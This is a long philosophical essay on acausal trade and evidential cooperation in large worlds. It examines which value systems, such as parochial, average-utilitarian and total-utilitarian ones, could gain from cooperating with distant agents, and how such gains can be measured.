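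Too many suppliers can also use up the surplus. If a porous agent has a million units to give away and a cookie takes one unit to make, a thousand makers would receive 1,000 units each, while a million makers would receive one unit each, which only replaces what they used. Bostrom proposes that the AI care only about cookies from a limited number of the nearest civilisations. This prevents waste, but the AI then cares about fewer regions.

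Free-riding is another difficulty. If many agents want cookies, others may make so many kinds that each agent gets what it wants without giving anything in return. Bostrom would have the AI count only cookies that others made specifically to trade with it, but people's actual wishes rarely come with such a condition. Someone who wants a memorial in every region will usually be just as pleased with one built for some other reason, so she has little to gain from trade if most regions would build one anyway.

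## Values confined to one's own region or group

Someone who wants a memorial in every region cares about places she will never see, but many people care most about themselves, their families, their country or their species. Acausal trade may seem to offer nothing to people with such parochial values, because it can benefit them only through changes in other regions.

Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to gain from ECL:

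1. She cares at least partly about the state of the world, and not only about her own actions or states of mind.
2. She cares about what happens in regions where other cooperators may live.
3. Other cooperators can work out what she values in enough detail to act on it.
4. They have the power to promote it.
5. Everyone does better if all of them cooperate than if none does.

The paperclip queen and the staple king meet the first four conditions and fail the fifth. An agent who cares only about her own region fails the second condition. Loyalty to a nation, faith or species is harder to classify, because that nation, faith or species may exist in many regions.

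The first condition seems to exclude people whose ethics consists of rules for their own conduct. If someone's only moral aim is never to tell a lie, nothing that happens in another region can help her keep to it. Many people hold such views, at least in part. Oesterheld cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 44.1 per cent of philosophers identified as deontologists, who believe in duties that don't depend only on results, or as virtue ethicists, who emphasise character. Another 23.6 per cent identified as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results.

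But most people who refuse to lie or kill also want other people to lie and kill less. Distant agents can help fulfil that wish by making their own societies more honest and peaceful. In the same survey, 68.2 per cent of philosophers would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and 7.6 per cent would not, so most of them gave some weight to results. A person's rules may still limit what she can offer. A pacifist might refuse to build weapons for a distant agent but agree to build libraries in return for fewer wars elsewhere.

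The fourth condition can exclude even agents whose concerns extend well beyond their own region or group. Oesterheld's advanced math maximizers value a discovery wherever anyone makes it, but they will probably find most of what others could offer them on their own. They care a great deal about deep theorems and hardly at all about the three-billionth digit of π. A less gifted civilisation with far more computing power might reach some results that they could not, but it would have to guess which ones they would fail to find.

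### Values that outsiders can work out

Parochial values are also hard to discover from a distance. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a discussion of Oesterheld's proposal, notes that many agents probably understand simple value systems such as utilitarianism, while few understand parochial ones. A distant civilisation might guess that others dislike suffering, but it could hardly work out the dietary rules of a particular religion.

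How much it matters if an agent slightly misjudges a distant religion depends on how values are distributed. If they form small clusters with nothing in between, the agent produces something nobody wants, but if they form a continuous range, the mistake benefits believers in a slightly different religion. On Earth, many people follow the Bible and many follow the Quran, but few follow a mixture. Oesterheld thinks this is partly a historical accident. In a large multiverse, there may be planets where the Bible tells people to fast during Ramadan, and other mixtures may be just as common.

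*Commenting on MSR, Part 2* suggests that agents should mostly help value systems they know from experience. Doing so is evidence that civilisations with completely alien values also help the value systems they know. Followers of an obscure tradition would then receive help mainly from people who live alongside followers of the same tradition in other regions. But this help might never come if everyone chose the most obviously popular causes. The paper therefore proposes giving extra weight to values that are hard to benefit, and sometimes choosing a rare value system at random and studying what would help it.

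### Near and far values

People's preferences about their own surroundings can differ from their preferences about distant places. Oesterheld calls these near values and far values. For example, many people who favour legalising cannabis would be uncomfortable if their daughter or best friend started smoking it regularly.

Only far values, meaning preferences about what happens in distant places, matter in acausal trade. A distant agent can change only its own region, which is far from all its trading partners, so it can't affect local matters such as how someone's daughter behaves. A person who is fiercely parochial at home can still gain if she has some preference about what distant societies are like.

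Almost nobody has studied how people care about alien civilisations, so Oesterheld relies on construal level theory. According to this psychological theory, people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or social relation, or that are unlikely to happen. If these kinds of distance have similar effects, people's attitudes to the future may indicate their attitudes to other regions.

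Oesterheld's main evidence comes from experiments by the psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues. They asked people how a change today, such as legalising marijuana or limiting climate change, would affect society in 2050. Participants predicted effects on crime, poverty, technology, the economy and people's character. The only prediction that reliably affected their support for a change was whether it would make people more caring and moral. He also cites a finding by Jamie Luguri and Jaime Napier that abstract thinking weakens preferences for loyalty, authority and purity, which would make far values less parochial than near ones.

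Oesterheld treats these results as illustrations rather than a basis for action. Bain's participants didn't rate the overall welfare of the future societies, so they may have valued kindness as a sign of welfare. A devout Jain and a devout Salafist Muslim would also disagree about what makes people moral. Views about Earth's future may not extend to aliens, and findings in social psychology often fail to replicate.

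Recent work gives more reason to worry about replication. Keil (2020), in *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*, reported signs of publication bias in research on the theory and a median sample of only 48 people. The resulting project, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* by Calderon, Mac Giolla, Ask and colleagues (2026), tested four basic predictions on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. Distance in time raised abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study, and distance in space raised it by 0.04, compared with 0.55. Greater social distance appeared to make people think less abstractly, but the effect disappeared when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. Critics blame these results on inattentive participants and weak or confusing manipulations of distance, and report a new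 study that found an effect of distance in time.

The replication doesn't directly challenge Bain's results, but it weakens the case for applying them to other regions. It doesn't affect the reason for considering only far values, which is that distant agents can't promote near ones.

### Egoists, species loyalists and local altruists

A strict egoist, who cares only about her own life, fails the second condition because nothing in another region can make her life better. But if she also cares about exact copies of herself, agents in regions that contain such copies could benefit her by treating the copies well.

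She might also gain if her world were a simulation, since whoever ran it could improve her life directly. Replying to a reader of *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs* (Nguyen and Aldred 2024), an introduction to ECL, one author mentions simulations as a possible reason for people who don't care about distant places to take some interest in ECL. The author guesses this reason is weak and admits to not having thought through how ECL applies to indexical values, which refer to the holder's own identity, place or time.

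Species loyalists care about members of their own species, wherever they live. Oesterheld gives an extreme example, the Namuh-centrists. The Namuhs live in a distant part of the multiverse and have art, science, humour and advanced decision theory. They think about acausal cooperation even more readily than humans do, but they care only about Namuhs. Humans can do nothing for them, because Namuh bodies can't exist under our laws of physics and the Namuhs place no value on simulations of themselves.

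Humans therefore can't help the Namuhs, but others may be able to. A civilisation in a universe with suitable physics could create flourishing Namuhs or protect the ones already there. The Namuhs could then gain from acausal trade even though they care about only one species.

Oesterheld acknowledges that few people have values this narrow. Most people who favour humans also care somewhat about cats and dogs. Others favour humans because they think only humans have consciousness, language or free will. If beings elsewhere have these features, distant agents can promote such people's values by helping those beings.

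The same distinction applies to loyalty, authority and sanctity, which Oesterheld considers mostly tribal. Someone who reveres one particular prophet gains nothing when distant aliens revere their own. But someone who thinks all children should respect their parents may be glad if alien children do too. People in any region can fulfil her value, even though it may look like an attachment to her own tradition.

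A local altruist cares about everyone in her own region and nobody outside it. She may be as generous as a total utilitarian, even giving away all she owns. But she gains nothing from acausal trade, because anything a trading partner could do in return would benefit only people she doesn't care about.

### What a parochial agent could offer

An agent who can't gain from trade may still have plenty that others want. Suppose an egoist has 100 spare units of resources, and each unit can make 10 diamonds in her region. A distant diamond-lover would value those 1,000 diamonds, but the egoist, like the agent who wants only one memorial in total, has no motive to make them.

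Ordinary trade can sometimes give egoists a reason to let their resources serve distant values. An egoist might own a remote galaxy that she will never use. A neighbour with wider values could buy it from her with comforts she can enjoy at home, then fill it with diamonds as part of an acausal trade. She would gain from the sale, and he would gain from the acausal trade. Parochial agents' resources can therefore serve distant values, but only if someone within causal reach has the right motives and something to offer in exchange.

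Agents elsewhere would also benefit if the egoist came to care about more than herself. Oesterheld argues that cooperators in other regions would usually want people to care less about a particular nation, race or species for its own sake, because few outsiders share that attachment. This gives a committed nationalist no reason to welcome the change, even though other cooperators have reason to encourage it.

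### Help for agents who cannot repay it

In ECL, an agent need not be able to repay the agents who help her, as Oesterheld's donation ladder shows. Each player on a long list can either keep $2 or give $5 to the next player. The players reason alike, and none of them knows her own position. The first player can't receive a gift, and the last has nobody to give to.

No player can repay the one who helped her, but if a player gives, the player before her probably does too. On a list of 100, a player has a 99 per cent chance of having someone before her, so if all the players make the same choice, giving brings her an expected $4.95 instead of $2. Even on a list of two, giving brings her an expected $2.50.

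The correlation need not be perfect. If a gift is worth *b* to the recipient and costs the giver *c*, Oesterheld's condition for two agents who can help each other is

*b* > *c* / (*p* − *q*),

where *p* is the probability that the other agent gives if this one does, and *q* is the probability that the other gives if this one doesn't. If each has an 80 per cent chance of making the same choice as the other, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, so the gift must be worth at least five-thirds of what it costs. A $5 gift that costs $2 easily passes.

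One agent's decision can be evidence about what others will decide, even if their options look completely different. Nguyen and Aldred describe three agents, none of whom can repay her helper. One must decide whether to clap her hands, which would send money to another. She can think of this as a choice between keeping and giving, and if the others describe their choices the same way, her decision is evidence about theirs.

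By the same reasoning, an agent can have grounds to help people in a universe he doesn't care about. In another of Oesterheld's examples, Luca cares about conscious experience and believes that ordinary computation can't produce it. He thinks that some universes are entirely computable, so their inhabitants reason much as he does but feel nothing. They may care about Luca's universe, and he has found ways to promote their values there while sacrificing little of what he values. They can't benefit him in return, because he doesn't care what happens in their universes. Oesterheld argues that Luca should help them anyway, because this makes it more likely that agents in universes he does care about will promote *his* values. By the same argument, the Namuhs would have reason to help humans if other civilisations could help Namuhs.

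Oesterheld would exclude only agents who never cooperate on the basis of correlation. A stricter rule is risky, because if an agent looks for reasons to exclude others who can't repay her, she should expect agents who could help her to look for reasons to exclude her.

None of this helps a strictly parochial agent. Luca's partners lack the power to repay him, but he can still help them because they care about his universe. A strictly parochial agent cares only about her own region, so agents in other regions cannot help her, however much power anyone has. She is like a first player on the ladder who knows she is first, and so knows that no gift can reach her.

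If the players on the ladder know their positions, cooperation can fail for everyone. The first player keeps her $2, the second expects nothing from the first and keeps his, and so on down the list. Players who could commit before learning their positions would all agree to give. But a strictly parochial agent can't gain because of her values, not just her position, so a commitment made before she had those values would have to serve some other aim.

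### Discounting distant regions

An agent may care about distant regions, but less than about her own. In the tenfold specialisation example, trade replaced the widget-lover's 100 widgets at home with 1,000 in the other region. If each distant widget counts for a fraction *w* of a widget at home, trade changes her total from 100 to 1,000 × *w*, so she gains if *w* is greater than 1/10.

| Weight on distant widgets | Value without trade | Value if both regions specialise |
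|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 50 |

If she gives the other region a weight of 0.2, trade doubles the value she gets. At 0.1 she breaks even, and at 0.05 she loses half. The more productive the other region is, the less weight she needs to give it to gain from trade.

Even if the widget-lover gives distant widgets a weight of only 0.05, she could gain on better terms. Suppose the diamond-lover doesn't discount at all. He could spend all 100 of his units on widgets while she spends 30 of hers on diamonds. She would have 70 widgets at home and 1,000 far away, which count as 50, for a total of 120 instead of 100. He would have 300 diamonds instead of 100. In this example, both can gain whenever the product of their weights exceeds 0.01. An impartial agent can therefore trade with a fairly parochial one by accepting less favourable terms.

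#### More regions

The result also changes when there are many regions. Suppose there are *n* regions like the widget-lover's and *n* like the diamond-lover's, and she gives the same weight *w* to widgets in every region except her own. By default, her value is 100 + 100*w*(*n* − 1), because other widget-lovers make widgets too. If all the regions specialise, it is 1,000*wn*. Trade benefits her when

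*n* > (1 − *w*) / (9*w*).

With a weight of 0.05, she doesn't gain if there are two regions of each kind, but with three her value rises from 110 to 150. With a million of each, it rises almost tenfold, nearly as much as if she didn't discount, because most of the widgets that the widget-lovers give up are distant ones, which she discounts just as heavily as those she receives. Even with a weight of 0.001, she gains if there are more than 111 regions of each kind.

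The form of the discount therefore matters more than its size. Suppose that instead of using a fixed weight, she cares 1 per cent less about things for every extra million light years of distance. At 46 billion light years, roughly the edge of the observable universe, the weight is less than one part in 10²⁰⁰. Adding more distant regions makes almost no difference to her, because their weights shrink much faster than their number grows. For practical purposes she is a local altruist, even though her discount looks mild over short distances.

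### Universe-wide and mixed values

Finnveden similarly says that ECL matters to someone only if her values are what he calls universe-wide. This means that if she accepted that her decisions acausally affected an enormous number of distant worlds, most of the impact she cared about would be in those worlds. The widget-lover with a fixed weight of 0.05 meets this condition in a large enough multiverse, but the one whose discount grows with distance doesn't.

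Finnveden distinguishes universe-wide values from universalist values, which many agents across the universe share. An agent who wants paperclips everywhere has universe-wide values that may be extremely rare. The desire for one's own survival is probably very common, but each agent wants a different individual to survive, and distant agents can't help with that.

Finnveden thinks it is more realistic to see most people as having several sets of values, only some of them universe-wide, than as having values of just one kind. ECL then bears only on what to seek for the universe-wide values in a bargain with the person's other values.

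Suppose a woman devotes 95 of her 100 units of resources to herself and her family, and 5 to making widgets, which she values equally in every region. By default, the 5 units make 5 widgets. If she uses them to make 50 diamonds instead, and a similar agent in the other region makes 50 widgets, there are ten times as many widgets and her family loses nothing. But she has offered only a twentieth of what her region could supply.

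She might offer much more if she weighed her family's interests against her wider concerns at a fixed rate, since even a slight concern for shared goods can then outweigh private concerns. But Oesterheld points out that people may protect their private concerns from being outweighed. He suspects that most people care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches some threshold.

Finnveden leaves open whether people with partly universe-wide values would find it harder to influence agents whose values are wholly universe-wide. They might, if deciding to set aside a twentieth of their resources is mainly evidence about other people who divide their resources similarly.

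Acausal trade leaves out the strictly parochial part of a person's values, but it leaves out the whole person only if she has no wider concerns. Oesterheld infers from people's behaviour that most are altruistic to some extent but care more about what is near. People in rich countries would usually save a child drowning in a nearby pond, but they give relatively little to charity and prefer local causes, even though the same money would do more good in poor countries. Some may give locally only because they can see the results, which would make them less parochial than they appear. But even the most distant recipients of charity live on Earth, so gifts to them are weak evidence of concern for places that nobody here can ever reach.

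## Whether scope-sensitive aggregative values gain most

A total utilitarian has scope-sensitive, aggregative values, meaning that she adds up good and bad over all places and cares in proportion to the amount. She has no private concerns to protect from these wider ones.

Scope-sensitive aggregative values seem ideal for acausal trade. An agent with these values cares about distant goods as much as nearby ones, always has a use for more resources, and wants things that strangers can easily guess and produce. If the surplus is large, she can benefit from all of it. *Universes can specialize* calls the gains for an agent with linear values astronomical.

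She can also tolerate much uncertainty about how many partners she has. In his *Acausal Trade* series, Armstrong points out that a small chance of many agents serving a total-style value is worth as much as one agent certainly serving it. If each agent would make one unit of what she wants, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand agents is worth as much to her as one certain agent. Someone whose utility is the square root of the total would value that gamble only about 3 per cent as much as the certain agent.

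### Total and average utilitarians as partners

Armstrong finds total utilitarians particularly easy to trade with, because a partner only has to create more of what they want. He considers average utilitarians, who want to maximize the average welfare of all people, almost impossible to trade with. Extra copies of a good thing can make the outcome worse by their values.

Suppose the only people in existence are 1,000 in the average utilitarian's region, each with a welfare of 10. A distant partner creates another 1,000 people with a welfare of 6 each. Total welfare rises from 10,000 to 16,000, but the average falls from 10 to 8. If the partner instead copied her society exactly, the average would stay at 10 and she would still gain nothing. She would do best if a single agent built the best possible society and nobody else built anything.

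Armstrong places values with diminishing returns between these two. His example is a value that counts unique flourishing humans. Strangers can serve it for a while, but as the number of humans grows very large, more and more of them will duplicate people who already exist.

A value can also be simple and scope-sensitive, yet useless for acausal trade. Armstrong imagines an agent who wants a network with as many named nodes as possible, where every node knows the name of every other. A distant civilisation could easily understand this goal, but the nodes it built would never learn the names of the agent's nodes, so they couldn't be part of her network. Total utilitarians are good partners because they count each region's contribution separately.

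"Almost untradable" is too strong for average utilitarians, though. If the 1,000 people with a welfare of 6 were going to exist anyway, a partner who raised their welfare to 9 would lift the overall average from 8 to 9.5. An average utilitarian can therefore gain a great deal from trades that improve people's lives, even if she gains little from trades that add more people.

An average utilitarian may also want more lives in a large universe. Tarsney and Thomas describe a choice in a world of 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and the other creates new people with a welfare of 1.5. Average utilitarianism prefers the first option however many new people the second would create. But if a quadrillion people with an average welfare of zero also live elsewhere, creating 100 billion new people at 1.5 would raise the overall average about fifteen times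 as much as the first option would. If the people elsewhere had an average welfare of 2, creating the new people would lower the overall average.

An average utilitarian becomes a reasonable trading partner in a large world. But a partner who wants to help her by creating lives must know whether those lives would have welfare above the average for all of reality, while a total utilitarian's partner doesn't need to know that average.

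Uncertainty about the size of the world creates a further problem. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* argues that an average utilitarian's choices may depend overwhelmingly on the tiny probability that she is the only person in existence. An extra unit of welfare raises the average by a full unit if she is alone, but by only a trillionth of a unit if she is one of a trillion people. Suppose she can either gain 1 unit herself or provide 1,000 units to others. The selfish option has the higher expected value if she thinks the chance she is alone is above about one in a billion.

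This reduces her gains from trade, because trade can benefit her only in worlds that contain other agents, and she thinks much less is at stake in those worlds. A total utilitarian thinks more is at stake in worlds with more trading partners.

One reply is that an agent's own existence is evidence that many people exist. If she therefore treats a world of a trillion people as a trillion times more likely, this cancels the small effect of each unit on the average. She would then choose the selfish option only if she had started out about 99.9 per cent sure that she was alone. It is disputed whether people should reason this way.

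### Three ways to measure a gain

To say that one value system gains most, we need a way to compare gains across value systems, but utility functions have no common unit. Multiplying all of someone's utilities by a million doesn't change her choices, so the larger numbers aren't evidence that she gains more. Stein-Perlman suggests that traders might agree to give more power to preferences that can put vast resources to good use, but adds that this may not make sense, because it requires comparing how much different agents care. One could rescale every utility function to run from 0 to 1, but the choice of scale would then decide who gains most. Treutlein objects to rescaling even as a way of choosing a compromise.

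There are at least three yardsticks that avoid comparing units directly:

- the *utility multiple*, which is the agent's utility with trade divided by its utility without trade
- the *resource equivalent*, which is how many times more resources the agent would need in order to do as well without trade
- the *break-even chance*, which is the lowest probability of success at which the agent would stake everything it has by default on a trade.

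Suppose three agents value a good differently, and each has a million units of it. A successful trade would give each of them a billion units, and a failed one would leave them with none. The first agent's utility is the number of units, *x*. The second agent's utility is ln(1 + *x*), which rises more and more slowly as *x* grows. The third agent's utility reaches its maximum before *x* reaches a million.

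The break-even chance is

*p* = [*u*(default) − *u*(nothing)] / [*u*(success) − *u*(nothing)].

The linear agent needs a 0.1 per cent chance of success, which is a million divided by a billion. The logarithmic agent has a utility of about 13.8 by default and 20.7 if the trade succeeds, so it needs a 67 per cent chance. The satisfied agent has nothing to gain, so it never accepts a gamble that might fail.

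| Agent | Utility multiple | Resource equivalent | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |
| Logarithmic | 1.5 | 1,000 | 67 per cent |
| Already satisfied | 1 | 1 | never accepts |

The utility multiple is the least reliable of the three, because it depends on which outcome is assigned zero utility. Adding 100 to the logarithmic agent's utility would not change its choices, but would reduce its multiple from 1.5 to 1.06. For an agent who counts each unit of suffering as −1 and sees the total improve from −1,000 to −1, the multiple makes no sense. The multiple works best when there is a natural zero, such as a world with none of the widgets an agent wants.

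The linear and logarithmic agents gain equally when measured by resource equivalent. Both prefer more units to fewer, so either would need a thousand times its original resources to do as well alone. The measure doesn't depend on how steeply an agent's utility rises between a million and a billion units.

This yardstick can even favour values that are far from linear. Suppose the garden lover and the library lover again have 100 units each, but each now calculates utility by raising the amount of their good in each region to the power 0.1 and adding the results. If both split their regions evenly between gardens and libraries, each agent's utility rises by 87 per cent. To do as well without trade, the garden lover would need 51,200 units at home, 512 times what she has. Two linear agents in the same position would gain nothing. The agent who wants a memorial in every region is a more extreme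 case, since no amount of resources at home would get her a memorial in another region.

Rescaling a utility function or moving its zero does not change the break-even chance, because both changes cancel out of the formula. This measure also most clearly supports the claim that linear values gain most. But it depends on how much an agent fears losing everything as well as how much it wants to win. If a failed trade lost only 1 per cent of the default holdings, the linear agent would need a 0.001 per cent chance of success and the logarithmic agent about 0.15 per cent. The linear agent would still accept much worse odds, but both would take a trade with a 1 per cent chance of success.

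The gap almost disappears if the logarithmic agent cares about a vast total, because its utility is then nearly linear over the amounts at stake. If a trillion units exist elsewhere whatever happens, it would stake its million at almost the same odds as the linear agent, and only the satisfied agent would still refuse.

### Where a linear agent's surplus comes from

All three yardsticks measured a trade that turned a million units into a billion, but having linear values doesn't make such a trade available. The paperclip queen would stake all her steel on a 0.1 per cent chance of a thousandfold gain, but the staple king can't offer her one. If two linear agents are equally productive in both goods and have no hybrid or shared good to make, trade between them creates no surplus.

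Linear agents do better with partners who are easier to satisfy. Forethought imagines a future society in which most people have common-sense ethical views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into the utopia they want, while the utilitarians use all other reachable galaxies. Each group would then get a future close to the best it could hope for.

If the utilitarians had started with one galaxy in a thousand, they would end up with nearly a thousand times as much. Measured in equivalent resources, the majority would gain much less, since they might have been able to build most of their utopia anyway. The groups in this example can meet and bargain. In a trade between regions, the majority would also need to want something in the utilitarians' region, or they would have no reason to hand over their spare galaxies.

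Gains of this kind are largest when linear values are rare. Suppose linear agents control a share *s* of all resources, and easily satisfied agents, who each want one small structure in every region, control the rest. If all regions are equally productive and the structures take a negligible amount of resources, the linear agents can at most multiply their holdings by

1/*s*.

If agents with linear values start with a tenth of all resources, they could gain almost tenfold. If they start with nine-tenths, they could gain only about 11 per cent, because others have little left to give them. If nearly everyone has linear values, a total utilitarian would therefore have fewer trades of this sort available and would depend more on specialisation between regions and on consensus goods, which can yield more as more linear agents take part.

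### Whether linear preferences will be common

Forethought finds it plausible that people will have linear preferences, partly because of an argument from population ethics, the study of how to value populations of different sizes. The argument, which draws on *Population Issues in Social Choice Theory* by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, is that among views that meet some standard technical conditions, only those that are linear in the number of people at a given level of welfare are separable in space and time.

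A view is separable if people who are unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Let *X* and *Y* be two possible populations, and let *Z* be a group that exists either way. Separability requires that *X* and *Z* together are better than *Y* and *Z* together exactly when *X* is better than *Y*. Average utilitarianism violates this, because it implies that whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

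*Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) arrives at additive values in a different way. Its motivating example involves two people, Ann and Bob, and a choice between two options whose results depend on which of two states occurs. We can assume the states are equally likely.

| State | Option F | Option G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 9 |
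| 2 | Ann never exists, Bob 7 | Ann never exists, Bob 1 |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob is certain to exist, and he has an even chance of welfare 1 or 7 under F and of 1 or 9 under G, so G is better for him. But the expected average welfare is 4 under F and 3 under G, so an average utilitarian who maximises it would choose F. The expected total is 4.5 under F and 5.5 under G.

The paper's central axiom concerns cases like Bob's, where someone who is sure to exist has better prospects under one option. It doesn't require comparing existence with nonexistence, a comparison many philosophers find obscure. Together with other axioms, it leads to total utilitarianism under risk. Someone who accepted that conclusion would also take the same long-odds bets as the linear agent, as long as each unit at stake added the same amount of welfare.

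These are serious arguments for additive values, but such values can be hard for strangers to serve. Critical-level utilitarianism, which Tarsney and Thomas also discuss, subtracts a fixed amount *c* from each person's welfare before adding up. Suppose *c* is 2 and a distant partner creates a billion people with a welfare of 1 each. A total utilitarian counts this as a gain of a billion, and a critical-level utilitarian as a loss of a billion. Both views are separable and linear in the number of people, but a partner who mistook one for the other would do harm.

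The arguments also concern what an impartial person should value. They may persuade few people, and they don't cover selfish wishes, which can be linear too. Forethought mentions people who might want more and more shrines to their own image, or more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. If the shrine builder cares only about shrines in her own galaxies, acausal trade can't help her, however many she wants. The art collector cares about her lead over a rival, so a deal that gave both of them more art would help her only if it increased that lead.

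Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists might make up about ten in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences. With *N* at 1,000, altruists would be 0.1 per cent of everyone and 1 per cent of those with linear preferences. If this guess is about right, evidence that linear preferences are common would not be enough to show that scope-sensitive aggregative values are common too.

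### Whether linear preferences will control most resources

People with linear preferences may come to own most resources even if they are few, because, as Forethought argues, they are more willing than others to give up secure resources near Earth for riskier distant ones.

An invented gamble shows how extreme this could be. Each round, an agent can stake any part of its resources, with an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it. A linear agent stakes everything every time, because doing so multiplies its expected resources by 1.5. After ten rounds, its expected holdings are about 58 times what it started with, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left. An agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its resources stakes a quarter of them each round. If it wins five rounds and loses five, it ends with about 1.8 times what it started with.

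If thousands of linear agents take independent gambles, a few will probably win enormous amounts, and linear agents as a group will own far more than the cautious ones. But if they all bet on the same unknown fact, such as whether aliens have settled most distant galaxies, they may all lose, leaving the region to the cautious agents. Forethought's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about expected holdings, or about the total over many regions with different luck, than as a prediction about any one civilisation.

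That may be enough for a total utilitarian. Because she cares about the total, she would accept having no influence in most regions in return for a great deal in a few. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* describes a similar bargain, in which a total utilitarian gives up influence in this universe for influence in universes with much larger resources. She could gain enormously by her own values, even if people here saw her influence shrink.

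Patience is another possible advantage. Forethought notes that people with impartial and altruistic views are more likely to save, since they care about helping others later as well as themselves now. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, but one spends less, so its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year while the other's grows by 3 per cent. After a century the savers have nearly seven times as much as the spenders, and after a thousand years more than 200 million times.

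But the savers need not be altruists. Someone who wants to own as many galaxies as possible, and doesn't mind waiting, has the same reason to save. Savers may also have too little time to build a large lead in wealth, because people might soon make lasting decisions about who controls distant resources. If those decisions came after a century, the savers in this example would hold about 87 per cent of the two groups' wealth, compared with about 55 per cent after ten years.

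## How different the trading partners' values are

Total utilitarians can gain from trade only if some other agents want something different, regardless of their own resources. Two total utilitarians in separate regions already make what the other wants. ECL also requires that partners' decisions be evidence about one another, which is more likely if they think alike. Both requirements are easy to meet if agents can reason alike and still want different things. But if agents who reason alike mostly want the same things, the gains from trade may be small even in a vast multiverse.

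### Complete agreement and complete disagreement

If every agent capable of acausal trade came to hold the same impartial values, each would by default already make what everyone considers best, so there would be almost nothing to trade. Oesterheld notes that such agents may still need to coordinate, for example to avoid all proving a theorem that they want proved only once. Agents that each value their own survival would not count as sharing values, because each wants a different agent to survive.

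At the other extreme, no two agents value any of the same things. There are then no consensus goods, because these need at least a weak shared concern. Agents can still gain from specialisation, which doesn't require shared values. In the tenfold example, neither the widget-lover nor the diamond-lover had any use for what the other valued.

Suppose instead that each agent in that example also values the other's good, but only 5 per cent as much as her own. By default, the widget-lover has 100 widgets and counts the other region's 100 diamonds as 5 more, for a total of 105. If both regions specialise, she gets 1,050, which is still a tenfold gain. But if each agent values the other's good 20 per cent as much as her own, 10 diamonds are worth 2 widgets to the widget-lover. A unit of resources in her region makes either 1 widget or 10 diamonds, so she makes diamonds even without trade. The diamond-lover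 makes widgets for the same reason. Each already has 1,200 by default, so trade adds nothing.

Shared values can remove the gain from trade while making the outcome better for everyone. This happens when people care enough about a good they all value to produce it without trading.

### The case for independence

Some moral realists think that any rational agent who studies morality will discover objective moral facts. If rationality also leads agents to ECL, perhaps everyone who practises it will end up with the same values. Oesterheld replies that agents don't need to find the one correct decision theory in order to cooperate, because several theories recommend it. He also sees no sign of convergence among people who have thought about the subject. For example, Yudkowsky and Tomasik both think that decision theory must consider more than what an action causes, yet their values differ considerably.

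Oesterheld's main argument is that a decision theory is about how agents should pursue their goals, not which goals they should have. He illustrates this with a donation game for sadists. The twenty players enjoy only torturing others, and they receive hours with a victim instead of dollars. They reason alike, so each gets more hours if she cooperates. Morally they ought to defect, because that would mean less torture. But defecting would serve their goals badly, so they have no reason to adopt a decision theory that requires it. Oesterheld concludes that agents with many different values could use the same decision theory.

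The example supports that conclusion, but the sadists correlate because Oesterheld stipulates that they do, so it doesn't show that a sadist's decision is evidence about a philanthropist's. Similarly, the example of Yudkowsky and Tomasik shows that two people can share a view of decision theory without sharing values, but it doesn't show how much one's choice reveals about the other's.

Oesterheld's general account of correlation helps fill this gap. If someone acts only for a particular reason, her action is no evidence about agents who don't have that reason. Someone who helps distant art lovers because she is fond of art learns nothing about what suffering reducers will do. But if she helps them because everyone does better when everyone helps, agents with quite different goals can have the same reason, so her decision might be evidence about theirs.

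Oesterheld accepts that values and ways of deciding may be correlated in practice, but he thinks it very unlikely that the correlation is strong enough to make cooperation much less important.

### The case against

DiGiovanni thinks it's plausible that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. His doubts about ECL as a guide to action probably extend to advanced superintelligences. In a later note, he wrote that he thinks the argument "basically holds up".

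This is compatible with much of what Oesterheld says. Agents with any goals could adopt evidential decision theory, which means evaluating an action by what it is evidence for. Each agent's decisions could still correlate mainly with those of agents who share her goals.

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, a LessWrong post written in 2023, Jim Buhler gives reasons to expect this. He argues that compatible decision theories are not enough to link two agents' decisions. The agents must also process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, so that they reach matching beliefs about whether their decisions are linked. He thinks people underestimate how rare this is. Buhler says the post may not reflect his current views and that DiGiovanni makes the same case better.

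Buhler's example is a young woman who wants a career preventing suffering on a vast scale. Her response to an argument for ECL may depend on her mood and on who presents it, so even two versions of her, on different days, might reach beliefs that are not linked. An agent with a completely different origin would need to arrive at the same way of thinking by another route. Buhler compares this to evolution, where two animals that look and behave exactly alike usually have a common ancestor. He therefore expects an agent's counterparts (those whose decisions are linked to hers) to either roughly share her values or have values she can hardly predict.

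The fragility of these links supports Buhler's conclusion less than it seems to. If mood and presentation can break the link between two versions of the same woman, they weaken her correlation with like-minded agents as well as with others. The comparison with evolution supports the conclusion better, because a common origin would tend to produce both similar reasoning and similar values. For simplicity, Buhler treats decisions as either linked or not. If correlation comes in degrees, a distant agent who reasons somewhat like her can still matter to her decision.

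### When helping others pays

The dispute matters because an agent's decision is evidence about two groups. If she helps other value systems, more agents with different values will probably help hers. But more agents who share her values will probably also divert resources away from them. Helping pays when

*N*_d × *r*_d × *b* > *N*_s × *r*_s × *c*.

Here *N*_d is the number of agents whose values differ from hers, and *N*_s is the number who share her values, including herself. The average correlations *r*_d and *r*_s measure how much more likely an agent in each group is to help if she does. Her values gain *b* when an agent with different values helps, and lose *c* when an agent who shares them helps others.

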